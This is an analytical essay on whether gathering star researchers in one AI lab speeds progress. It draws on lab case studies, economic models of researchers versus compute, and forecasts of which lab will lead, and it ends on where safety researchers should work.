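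Google began to fall behind on the index before the two men left, and it didn't recover until the end of September. It had shared first place in April, but by early June OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models and Google's best was about 4 points behind the leader. Gemini 4 Argon, released on September 30, was Google's first large model in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It scored 53, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the index. Google's researchers must have been making progress toward that 23-point gain for months while the company's position in the rankings got worse.

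Because of this delay, an October ranking can't measure what Google lost in July. Meta's new lab needed about nine months to release its first model. If Carbon took as long, work on it began in late January, and Shazeer and Jumper were at Google for more than half of the project. Any damage from their departure would show mainly in later models. Updates can be quicker (Meta released four versions of Muse Spark in five months), but they still build on the original model's design decisions.

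Jumper's case is also a poor test because he is famous for predicting the shapes of proteins, while the index measures how well general-purpose models write code, answer questions and complete office work. Google could lose some of its ability in biology without its score falling.

The top-ranked model also changes too often to reveal much about a lab's staff. Three weeks after Carbon took the lead, Google released a better model, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that it scored 61 but ranked third. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of it. Google's lead in late October would have suggested that it could do without Shazeer and Jumper, but by mid-November their two new employers were in front, which might have suggested the opposite. Neither conclusion would be sound, because four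 months is also too short for the two men to have had much effect on their new employers' models.

The Google case does show that a large lab can lose two very famous people without immediately collapsing. Google had other researchers who knew how to finish the models in progress, and it had money. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, enough to leave its free cash flow at about negative $9 billion.

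### DeepSeek and the lab without famous recruits

The Chinese lab DeepSeek has a reputation for building strong models with few recruits from famous labs, though its hiring is harder to verify than its results. In June 2026, its V4 Pro scored 51.5, about 10 points behind the leader and almost the same as Muse Spark in April. In November, its V4.1 Flash scored 33 on the harder index, somewhat below Meta's much cheaper Muse Ember.

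If the account of its hiring is right, DeepSeek roughly matched Meta's level of that spring without a comparable group of famous researchers. That would be evidence against the idea that a lab needs famous recruits to get close to the frontier. Ability could still matter, because DeepSeek may have found excellent researchers before they became well known. A lab that is good at this might have a high talent density that outsiders recognise only after its models succeed.

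DeepSeek also benefited from what others had discovered. Because ideas spread between labs, a lab can follow the leaders with fewer stars than it takes to lead. It is reasonable to compare DeepSeek with Meta, since both were catching up, but a comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic would have to account for a follower knowing which approaches have worked.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows the main differences between the labs. They also range in size from about 50 people in Meta's superintelligence unit in 2025 to roughly 5,300 at Anthropic in 2026. The scores are for November 2026.

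| Lab | How it gathered stars | Money and computing power | Notable moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Rapid hiring from rivals in 2025 | Promised recruits unlimited computing power | Pang, Yu and Tulloch out, Metz in | Muse Wonder at 44 |
| Anthropic | Founders left OpenAI together, others joined later | Pays $1.25 billion a month for one data centre | Karpathy and Jumper in | Claude Fable 5.2 in first place |
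| Thinking Machines Lab | Well-known founders | Raised about $2 billion | Four co-founders out within a year | Small open model at 20 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Well-known founders | Raised $3 billion | Chief executive out | No model among the leaders |
| Google DeepMind | Merger of two groups in 2023 | Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in one quarter | Shazeer and Jumper out | Gemini 4 Neon third at 61 |
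| DeepSeek | Reputedly few famous recruits | Unclear | Unclear | V4.1 Flash at 33 |

The two labs that gathered stars but lacked computing power have the weakest visible results, while the leading labs have both stars and computing power. This fits the view that stars need chips to be useful, but it fits equally well with the view that chips account for most of the progress and stars join the labs that have them. Chips don't guarantee the lead, though. xAI had enough to rent out an entire data centre, but its Grok 4.6 only tied with Muse Spark 1.3 in September.

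Data is harder to observe. When Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, it hired Wang and also got closer to a supplier of training data. Better data could have improved Muse Spark even with Meta's old staff. In the same months, Meta appointed a new head of AI and set up a separate core team. Comparing Llama 4 with Muse Spark therefore measures the combined effect of the recruits, the chips, the data and the new management.

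Scores also rise with time alone. GPT-5.4 shared first place in April 2026, but by July it had the same score as Muse Spark 1.1, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and one of OpenAI's cheaper models. By mid-July, six labs had a model above 50, including the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A lab with no famous hires could have gained a lot over the same year by adopting what had become common practice. No company with as many chips as Meta or more has gone without such hires, so the right comparison for Meta doesn't exist.

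The choice of cases also causes bias. People discuss Meta because its offers were enormous and Anthropic because it succeeded. They rarely mention Adept or Essential AI, two start-ups that Parmar co-founded before joining Anthropic. Adept raised $415 million and Essential AI about $65 million, and both had a co-inventor of the transformer. A fair count would include every lab that began with a group of stars, and labs that built good models before their researchers were well known.

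## Whether researchers or computing power limit AI progress

The start-ups that gathered famous researchers without many chips are still well behind the largest labs. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits AI research more than a shortage of skill, moving researchers between labs can't speed it up much, because nobody can test more ideas than before. Where researchers work could matter a great deal if labs mainly lack skill.

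Economists study such limits with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. AI research has two main inputs: experiment compute (*K*), the computing power a lab uses to test research ideas, and effective labour (*L*), which counts how good the researchers are as well as how many there are. A common formula, with equal weight on each, is:

output = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

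Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case plenty of one is little use without the other. If σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of *K* × *L*.

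Suppose both inputs start at 1, which makes output 1 as well, and only labour grows.

| Elasticity | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

Rearranging human researchers will not multiply their effective labour by ten. The studies of scientists who lost coauthors implied a gain of at most about 20% from working together. A 20% increase in *L* raises output by 9–10% at all three elasticities. The elasticity matters more when a lab's inputs are out of balance. If the lab already has ten times as much labour, another 20% adds only 1.5% to output at an elasticity of 0.5, but 15% at an elasticity of 2.

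### How much weight to give researchers

For small changes, the weight on labour matters more than the elasticity, and a weight of one half was only a convenient choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how to infer the weight from a lab's budget. A lab that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output, since otherwise it could get more research by moving money from one input to the other. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Labour's share is around 70% in research and development across the economy, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

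METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts the weight between 0.12 and 0.35, with an elasticity of 1, and describes its parameter values as basically educated guesses.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its compute grew no faster than usual. They thought this 900-fold increase in labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. At an elasticity of 1, these estimates imply a weight on labour between 0.10 and 0.44.

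| Basis for the weight | Weight on labour | Extra output from 20% more effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with five AI researchers | 0.10–0.44 | 2–8% |
| Guesses for a forecasting model | 0.12–0.35 | 2–7% |
| Salaries in AI model development | About 0.33 | 6% |
| Salaries in all research and development | About 0.70 | 14% |

The interview figures are especially rough because nobody has experienced a 900-fold increase in labour. But the three estimates for AI are similar, and suggest that if a lab's researchers became 20% more productive, the lab would lose most of that gain to the shortage of compute.

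### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at AI labs. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, so they could check how much compute per employee rose in response. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute researchers for compute.

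They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its frontier models, because a realistic test of an idea needs more chips as models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more frontier-sized experiments.

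The estimates differ so much because raw computing power got cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive. Both could happen at the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, staff at frontier labs two- to threefold, and the compute used to train models four- to fivefold. Each year, a lab that grew at the middle of these rates would have about 30% more chips per employee but could run about 70% fewer frontier-sized experiments per employee.

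Over the same period, staff made up a shrinking share of labs' spending. Labs may have chosen to replace people with chips because computing power was cheap, or they may have had to pay for increasingly expensive experiments because people couldn't replace them.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every lab in every year. The second estimate therefore depends on changes in headcount rather than on observed choices about how many experiments to run, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

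They repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Version | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But with different chip prices, the raw-compute estimate drops below 1, which implies that researchers and compute are complements instead of substitutes.

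Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive". They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are strong complements.

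Until someone does this, modellers have to choose a value or avoid the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could strongly complement labour but leaves it out of its model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes the two are slight complements, with an elasticity of about 0.87. If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour then produces 2.9 times the output, compared with 3.2 times at METR's value of 1. That difference is too small to matter for any lab that hires human researchers.

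### The penalty for working in parallel

Ten researchers rarely do ten times as much as one in the same period, because some test the same idea and others have to wait for a colleague's result. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising the combined research effort to a power λ of at most 1. The AI Futures Project applies a similar penalty to coding labour, with a power of about 0.5. Twice as many coders then do only about 1.4 times as much useful work, and a lab needs about four times as many coders to double the work done.

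The penalty comes from having more people, so a lab can avoid it by hiring better researchers instead of more of them. One researcher who works twice as fast as a colleague may be worth more than two ordinary researchers, because two people can duplicate each other's experiments or have to wait for each other. This gives labs a reason to pay more for better researchers even if the differences in ability are modest.

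Diminishing returns from adding coders are a reason to split up large labs only if the smaller labs don't duplicate too much of each other's work, as secretive labs often do. If a lab's output grows with the square root of its number of coders, 100 coders in one lab do 10 units of work, while two labs of 50 do about 7 each. The field gets about 14 units if the two labs make entirely different discoveries, but only about 7 if they make exactly the same ones.

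### Research taste in the AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which it defines broadly enough to include setting research directions and learning from results. In the model:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and research taste is the value a lab gets from each experiment. The forecasting project behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the median researcher a taste of 1. It originally gave a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7, but in the update its three forecasters raised this to 4, 4 and 4.35, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. The project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Even so, a fourfold gap in taste is much smaller than the differences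 in pay.

In the model, a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. If ten people with a taste of 3.7 join 100 median researchers, the average rises from 1 to 1.25. Another ten raise it to 1.45, and ten more to 1.62. Adding stars therefore has diminishing returns, and the model includes no way for them to improve each other's taste. Because the model assumes that gathering stars isn't superadditive, it can't be used to test whether that's true.

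A simple average may also describe a lab poorly. If three people choose the research directions for everyone else, the lab's taste may be close to theirs. The first few stars would then matter much more than in the model, and the twentieth much less.

The exact numbers matter less than the fact that research taste multiplies the whole research effort. A 20% improvement in taste raises that effort by 20%, however scarce compute is, whereas 20% more of other labour might add only 2–8%. A chip shortage therefore removes most of the benefit of gathering researchers if being together only helps them work faster, but much less if they help each other choose better experiments.

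### Why labs might pay so much when compute is scarce

High salaries don't necessarily mean that labs are short of people rather than chips. Even if compute were the main limit, a lab could pay a great deal for a slightly better researcher, because small leads are so profitable. The price of using a given level of AI falls quickly once rivals can match it, so a lab earns its best margins while its model is ahead.

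Suppose a leading model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival catches up. A researcher who speeds up a 12-month project by 5% brings the launch forward by about 17 days, which is worth more than $500 million to the lab but hardly changes the pace of AI research as a whole. This argument also fits the huge sums that labs spend on chips and the continued appearance of new competitors with enough capital. If it is right, gathering elite researchers in one lab affects who makes the profit more than how fast AI advances.

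The opposing argument is that scarce compute makes it more valuable to choose experiments well, as in Epoch AI's example of a lab that can run only ten experiments. Public estimates suggest that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments. If so, getting 1% more from each dollar is worth at least $50 million a year, and hiring a few researchers who are better at choosing experiments would be a cheap way to get it.

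Compute is scarce in both arguments. They differ over how much better the best researchers are at choosing experiments than the next best, and the people Forethought interviewed disagreed about this too. One thought that many researchers already choose very well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If so, someone who picked those more often would get much more from the same chips.

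The answer also depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Whitfill and Wu note that a lab able to extrapolate reliably from tests at a thousandth of full size could run a thousand times as many. Results from small experiments do sometimes carry over to large models. In a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, a few researchers with little compute developed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that Muon cut the contest's training time by 21%, and that the developers of Kimi K2, a frontier model with a trillion parameters, later adopted it.

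Other methods work only at large scale. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining methods improve 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, small experiments miss many of the gains, and good research taste can't fully make up for a lack of computing power.

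Some research needs little compute. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks, was limited more by talent than by chips. Small experiments also depended mainly on how fast people could write code, though AI systems now do much of that work. A lab would probably gain more from gathering elite researchers for this kind of research than for pretraining. Forethought cautions that it found its five interviewees through its own contacts and they probably represent people who expect fast progress.

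### More researchers on the same chips

A lab that hires elite researchers without buying more chips has to divide the same computing power among more people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes how a lab might divide its compute in a typical month. Most of it goes to one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, and other teams use the chips while it writes code or studies the results. If few chips are idle, a new team can run its experiments only by displacing another team's.

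Suppose 20 ordinary teams share 100 experiments a month and get an insight from 20% of them. Then five elite teams join, who get an insight from 30% of their experiments.

| What the lab does | Experiments a month | Insights a month |
|---|---|---|
| Hires nobody | 100 | 20 |
| Adds five star teams, no extra chips | 100 | 22 |
| Replaces five ordinary teams with star teams | 100 | 22.5 |
| Adds five star teams and 25% more chips | 125 | 27.5 |

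Without more chips, the lab has 25% more teams but produces only 10% more insights. Replacing ordinary teams with star teams would work slightly better than adding star teams, because each star team would then get five experiments a month instead of four. The lab could also give its star teams a larger share of the computing power, which would leave less for the other teams.

The example assumes that a team's fifth experiment is as promising as its first. If teams test their best ideas first, they will drop the weakest ones when they have to share computing power, so spreading it across more teams will do less harm.

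The loss at the stars' old lab is also small, because the teams that stay can use the chips the stars leave behind. If the old lab has 20 ordinary teams left and also runs 100 experiments a month, its output falls from 22 insights a month to 20, which exactly cancels the gain at the new lab. If it can run only 50 experiments, its output falls from 11 to 10, and the field gains one insight a month. So when compute is the tighter limit, moving stars to a lab with more chips can help the field even if they don't make each other more productive.

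### Picking the same apples

Extra researchers may add little even with plenty of chips, if they all find the same ideas. Epoch AI made this point with the apple-picking model, which Cunningham and Shetty developed to describe AI agents that do research alongside people. In the full model, people can reach every apple on the tree but agents can reach only the lower ones:

apples remaining = *λe*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

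In this formula, *λ* is the share of apples the agents can reach (not the parallel-work penalty), *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are spending on humans and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples. Agents may pick quickly at first, but they can't reach the apples at the top of the tree, however much is spent on them. One agent might match one person, yet "two agents are not as good as two humans", because the second agent looks for the same apples the first has already picked.

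Researchers may also differ in which ideas they are able to find, although Cunningham and Shetty don't use the model that way. Suppose there are 100 undiscovered ideas. Very good researchers can reach the same 60, a star can reach all 100, and each person finds half of the remaining ideas within reach. The first very good researcher finds 30, the second 15 and the third 7.5. A fourth would add fewer than 4, while a star hired instead would add about 24, mostly ideas the others could never have found.

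A second star researcher with the same reach would add only about 12 ideas that are new to the field, whether in the same lab or another. But if the two worked in separate labs that kept their results secret, neither lab could build a model that used all of both researchers' ideas. Bringing them together can therefore produce a better model even if they don't find any more ideas.

Colleagues can avoid some of this overlap by dividing up the search. If the first two very good researchers shared what they had already tried, the second could search only the untried half, and together they would find all 60 ideas within reach instead of 45.

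That advantage disappears if the lab can't test its researchers' ideas. If every idea needs a large experiment and the lab has enough computing power for only 40, the pair will confirm at most 40 ideas whether or not they talk to each other.

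## Forecasting which labs will make capability and safety advances

A careful forecaster would first work out how often each lab has led and which labs have enough computing power to compete, and only then consider news that a famous researcher has changed employer. *All at One Company* calls talent density "the most honest leading indicator there is", and commentators often predict that the researcher's new employer will pull ahead, but a careful forecaster would give the news less weight than they do.

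### How often the lead changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year. The record then passed from one lab to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to dated scores from Epoch AI, though only three labs ever held it.

| Lab | Separate periods in the lead | Days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026 | Share of the time |
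|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 5% |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leading model since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures are the wrong base rate for a question about labs, because in eight of the 17 changes OpenAI replaced its own model. A lab's median time in the lead was about 11 weeks. Globaia, also using Epoch AI's data, later found that the record had passed between labs 12 times since GPT-4.

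During this period, a lab's track record over two years predicted future leadership much better than its position in a given week, so it would be a mistake to bet on a lab just because it leads today. When OpenAI held the record, it also held it six months later 92% of the time, compared with 9% for Anthropic or Google.

Even so, 80% would be too high a starting estimate for OpenAI, because eight periods in the lead is a small sample and some of the leads were tiny. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.48 points against 161.71 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. In the data behind another Epoch AI chart, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29, which would put OpenAI in front.

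Rankings also disagree. In April 2026, OpenAI's best model was four points ahead of Google's on Epoch AI's index, while the two companies tied for first on Artificial Analysis' index. Chatbot Arena instead ranks models by people's votes between two unlabelled answers. A forecast therefore has to name the ranking and the date. For most rankings, a sensible starting forecast would divide most of the probability among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and leave a few per cent for each serious challenger.

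### Adding computing power

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from early that year, ranked Google first in computing power, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet the last two had held Epoch AI's record for about 95% of the period in the table. The ranking is a rough judgement of total resources at one moment, and much of that computing power serves customers rather than research. Still, the comparison suggests that among very rich labs, having the most chips is a poor predictor of leading.

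However, labs with far fewer chips have never led, even when they had famous founders. Computing power is therefore more useful for identifying which labs can compete than for ranking them. A forecaster should raise their estimate of a lab's chances substantially when it first gets enough chips to train and test models at the frontier, but only a little when a lab that already has enough buys more.

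### What news of a star hire adds

Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of leading in a year's time and then makes a major star hire. Suppose also that labs that go on to lead are 1.5 times as likely as other labs to make such a hire. The lab's odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.375, which converts back into a probability:

new chance = 0.375 ÷ (1 + 0.375) = 27%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 20 out of 100 labs like this one will go on to lead. If 60% of those 20 hire stars and 40% of the other 80 do, then 12 future leaders and 32 other labs will have hired stars, and 12 out of 44 is 27%. The ratio of 1.5 between 60% and 40% is invented, and the lead has changed too few times for anyone to estimate the real ratio well.

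The signal weakens when rivals hire too, because only one lab can be first. A forecaster can multiply each lab's chance by its own ratio and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If a rival with a 40% chance makes an equally impressive hire, the first lab's chance rises only to 23%. If every lab makes such a hire, no lab's chance changes.

Forecasters should give more weight to a hire from a close rival, since it may also weaken that rival. But they shouldn't lower their forecast for a large lab much when it loses researchers, because OpenAI held Epoch AI's record for most of the year after Meta hired more than a dozen of its people.

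Hiring is also a weak signal because star researchers tend to join labs that are already ahead. Fortune (2025) reported in June that developers favoured Anthropic's Claude models and suggested that this could be drawing researchers to the company. The invented figures below, for 200 labs, show how researchers' preference for leading labs could make hiring look informative when it isn't.

| Labs | Hired stars | Of those, later led | Hired no stars | Of those, later led |
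|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong labs | 70 | 28 (40%) | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| 100 weak labs | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 90 | 30 (33%) | 110 | 20 (18%) |

In the bottom row, labs that hired stars were nearly twice as likely to lead as labs that didn't, and future leaders were 1.5 times as likely as the others to have hired stars. But strong labs led 40% of the time and weak labs 10%, whether or not they hired stars. In this example, if a forecaster already knows how strong a lab is, knowing whether it hired stars doesn't improve the forecast.

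Asking whether a hire is surprising for a lab in that position helps forecasters avoid counting the same strength twice. Another famous recruit joining Anthropic in 2026 was close to routine, and the same person joining a lab that star researchers had been leaving would have been more informative.

A hire can also be a useful signal even if the recruit contributes little. Someone who talks to several labs before choosing may learn about unpublished results, so their choice may reveal which lab is doing well. The choice is weaker evidence when that lab also offered the most money or the most valuable shares.

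### New ideas, leading models and lasting leads

Having the best new idea doesn't guarantee that a lab will have the best model or keep the lead if it does. OpenAI's InstructGPT showed in 2022 how much training on human feedback could improve a language model. According to *Reinforcement Learning 101*, the method was standard practice at every frontier lab within the year. A forecast that OpenAI would make an important advance would have been right, but the method did not give the company an advantage for long.

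Reasoning models are a similar case, in which OpenAI had to keep producing better models to stay in front. Its o1 led Epoch AI's index for just over three months, the longest lead of any model since GPT-4. About a month after o1's full release, DeepSeek's R1 matched it on mathematics and coding tests but was still three points behind on the index. Google then took the lead with its own reasoning model, and OpenAI regained it 16 days later with o3.

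Leads are also short on Chatbot Arena. Aigazine reports an analysis by the ranking's operator, LMArena, in which the average top model kept first place for about 35 days. Most top models fell out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven.

Hiring news should probably count most in forecasts of which labs will produce new ideas, because a few people can develop an idea with modest resources. It should count less in forecasts of which lab will have the leading model, because building one also takes a great deal of computing power, and least in forecasts of a lasting lead, because rivals copy what works. Meta's new lab took about nine months to release its first model, so a star hire should hardly change a forecast for the next quarter.

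### How past forecasts did

At least some forecasters did not overreact to Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025. On 23 August, about two months after the first big hires, traders in the play-money prediction market *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* put Meta's chance of finishing 2025 in first place at 2%.

Meta didn't finish first. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* shows Meta's price at 0.1% when a real-money market on the same question closed, after about $1.8 million of trading on Meta alone. The result was almost certain by then, so the final price is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and the August price is a fairer test.

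One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. The 2% forecast scores 0.0004, while a forecaster who was impressed by the hires and said 20% would score 0.04. The method of multiplying the odds by 1.5 would also have kept the forecast low, raising it only from 2% to 3%.

Forecasts about Google were less successful. In December 2025, shortly after Google's Gemini 3 Pro briefly took the record, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported the odds on Polymarket, a real-money betting site. Polymarket's prices for 2026, including some from May in its *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, can be compared with later results.

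| Date | Forecast | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google has the best model at the end of March 2026 | 74% | OpenAI led Epoch AI's index |
| December 2025 | Google has the best model at the end of June 2026 | 65% | Anthropic led Epoch AI's index |
| May 2026 | Google takes first place on Chatbot Arena by the end of 2026 | 77% | Google was first in early November |
| May 2026 | Meta takes first place on Chatbot Arena by the end of 2026 | 14% | Open until 31 December |

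On Epoch AI's index, the two December forecasts score 0.55 and 0.42, both worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50%. Polymarket settles such bets using Chatbot Arena, so these scores don't show who won money. The first forecast looks better on Artificial Analysis' index, where Google shared first place in April. But traders seem to have relied too much on one good month. Google's lead on Epoch AI's index lasted 23 days, and as Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) pointed out the following spring, the market leader was changing every few months.

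The May forecast for Google came true, since LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists Gemini 4 Carbon in first place on 3 November. Meta's 14% is hard to interpret because people had traded only $881 on it. Mistral was at 8% and the Chinese delivery company Meituan at 7% in the same market, which suggests small bets were keeping every outsider's price too high. In April, Meta's first new model was about six points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Meta had to make up about five months of progress by December.

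Meta's hires may have been a useful sign that it would rejoin the leading group, even though they were a poor reason to expect it to win. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google ranked seventh, but rose to first a few weeks later.

FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026, largely because of its talent. It ranked the five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average rank (2.0), ahead of Anthropic (2.6) and OpenAI (2.8), but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automation, and it ranked Anthropic first in both. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on Artificial Analysis' index.

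This is only weak evidence that talent helps predict the leader. Doubling the weight on talent alone would still have put Google first, with a weighted average of 2.17 to Anthropic's 2.33 (lower is better). Anthropic moves ahead only if the weight on automation is doubled too. FutureSearch also ranked Anthropic first on current model quality, so a forecaster who looked only at that would have picked Anthropic as well.

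### Where safety researchers work

Forecasts about safety need a different approach because the lab with the best model may not make the most safety progress, and one lab's safety work can benefit its rivals. The number of people working on safety is also uncertain. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate for the leading companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the total as about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

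These numbers don't match the companies' reputations well. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* says that people in its writer's social circle commonly believe Anthropic devotes the most resources to making AI go well, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second. Anthropic could still devote a larger share of its staff or chips to safety than OpenAI. The counts may also include different kinds of work, such as preventing misuse or running tests before a release.

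Another rough count, from September 2025, found about 600 people working on technical AI safety worldwide, twice as many as in 2022, but only about 15 of them at OpenAI. Hiring over the following six months can't plausibly explain the whole difference between 15 and 200, so differing definitions probably account for some of it. The September count included about 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, and about 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. If it is even roughly right, most technical safety researchers work outside the frontier labs.

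Well-known researchers have moved both between labs and out of them. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a non-profit and later joined the US government's AI safety institute, Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the British one, and Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, founded METR. These moves show that expertise has spread as well as concentrated, but a few well-known cases aren't enough to tell which trend is stronger.

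### Whether safety researchers should gather in one lab

The forum post *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* argued that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. Google has many able researchers and its own chips, so it could plausibly build the most capable models. It would then need a strong safety team. The post suggested that people chose Anthropic partly because its safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work, though they might do more good elsewhere.

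People who replied to the post defended gathering safety researchers in one lab. Strong researchers who work side by side can learn from one another and criticise each other's work. Anthropic probably also gives each of them more computing power, although the person who suggested this wasn't sure. A lab with a leading model can also let its safety staff study that model before anyone outside sees it. *All at One Company* adds that safety researchers attract more safety researchers.

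Another argument for gathering safety researchers in one lab is that they might influence its decisions. Ten extra safety researchers might have little effect at Google DeepMind, which is part of a much larger and more bureaucratic company, but they might help change policy at a smaller one. One participant thought that Anthropic could perhaps become "the one actually good scaling lab" and that having at least one would be valuable. The argument depends on leaders listening to their safety staff, and the same participant doubted that Anthropic's safety culture was good enough yet.

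According to another reply, the answer depends on whether safety at a lab is an O-ring process, in which every safeguard has to work, or a Swiss-cheese process, in which an accident happens only if all the safeguards fail. Suppose a lab has three independent safeguards, and a new team raises the reliability of one from 50% to 90%. The table shows how much this raises the lab's chance of avoiding an accident.

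| How the safeguards work | Other two are 90% reliable | Other two are 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| All three must work | +32 percentage points | +10 percentage points |
| One working safeguard is enough | +0.4 percentage points | +10 percentage points |

The team does more good at the careful lab if every safeguard has to work, but far more good at the careless lab if one working safeguard is enough, because the careful lab then hardly needs a third safeguard.

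The comparison changes again if an accident at any lab could harm everyone. Suppose one lab has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and another has a 50% chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 45%. A safety team that adds five percentage points at the safer lab raises this to 47.5%, while the same gain at the more dangerous lab raises it to 49.5%. This supports a Google DeepMind safety researcher's reply that every leading lab needs a good safety team. But if bureaucracy at the more dangerous lab limited the team's gain there to two points, the safer lab would be the better choice.

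Gathering researchers in one lab can also give them shared blind spots. People who work together, read the same internal documents and own shares in the same company may come to trust the same plan. One participant in the discussion thought Google DeepMind had done more on international coordination, while Anthropic had concentrated on rules a company sets for itself. Whichever approach is better, researchers would learn less if they all worked on only one.

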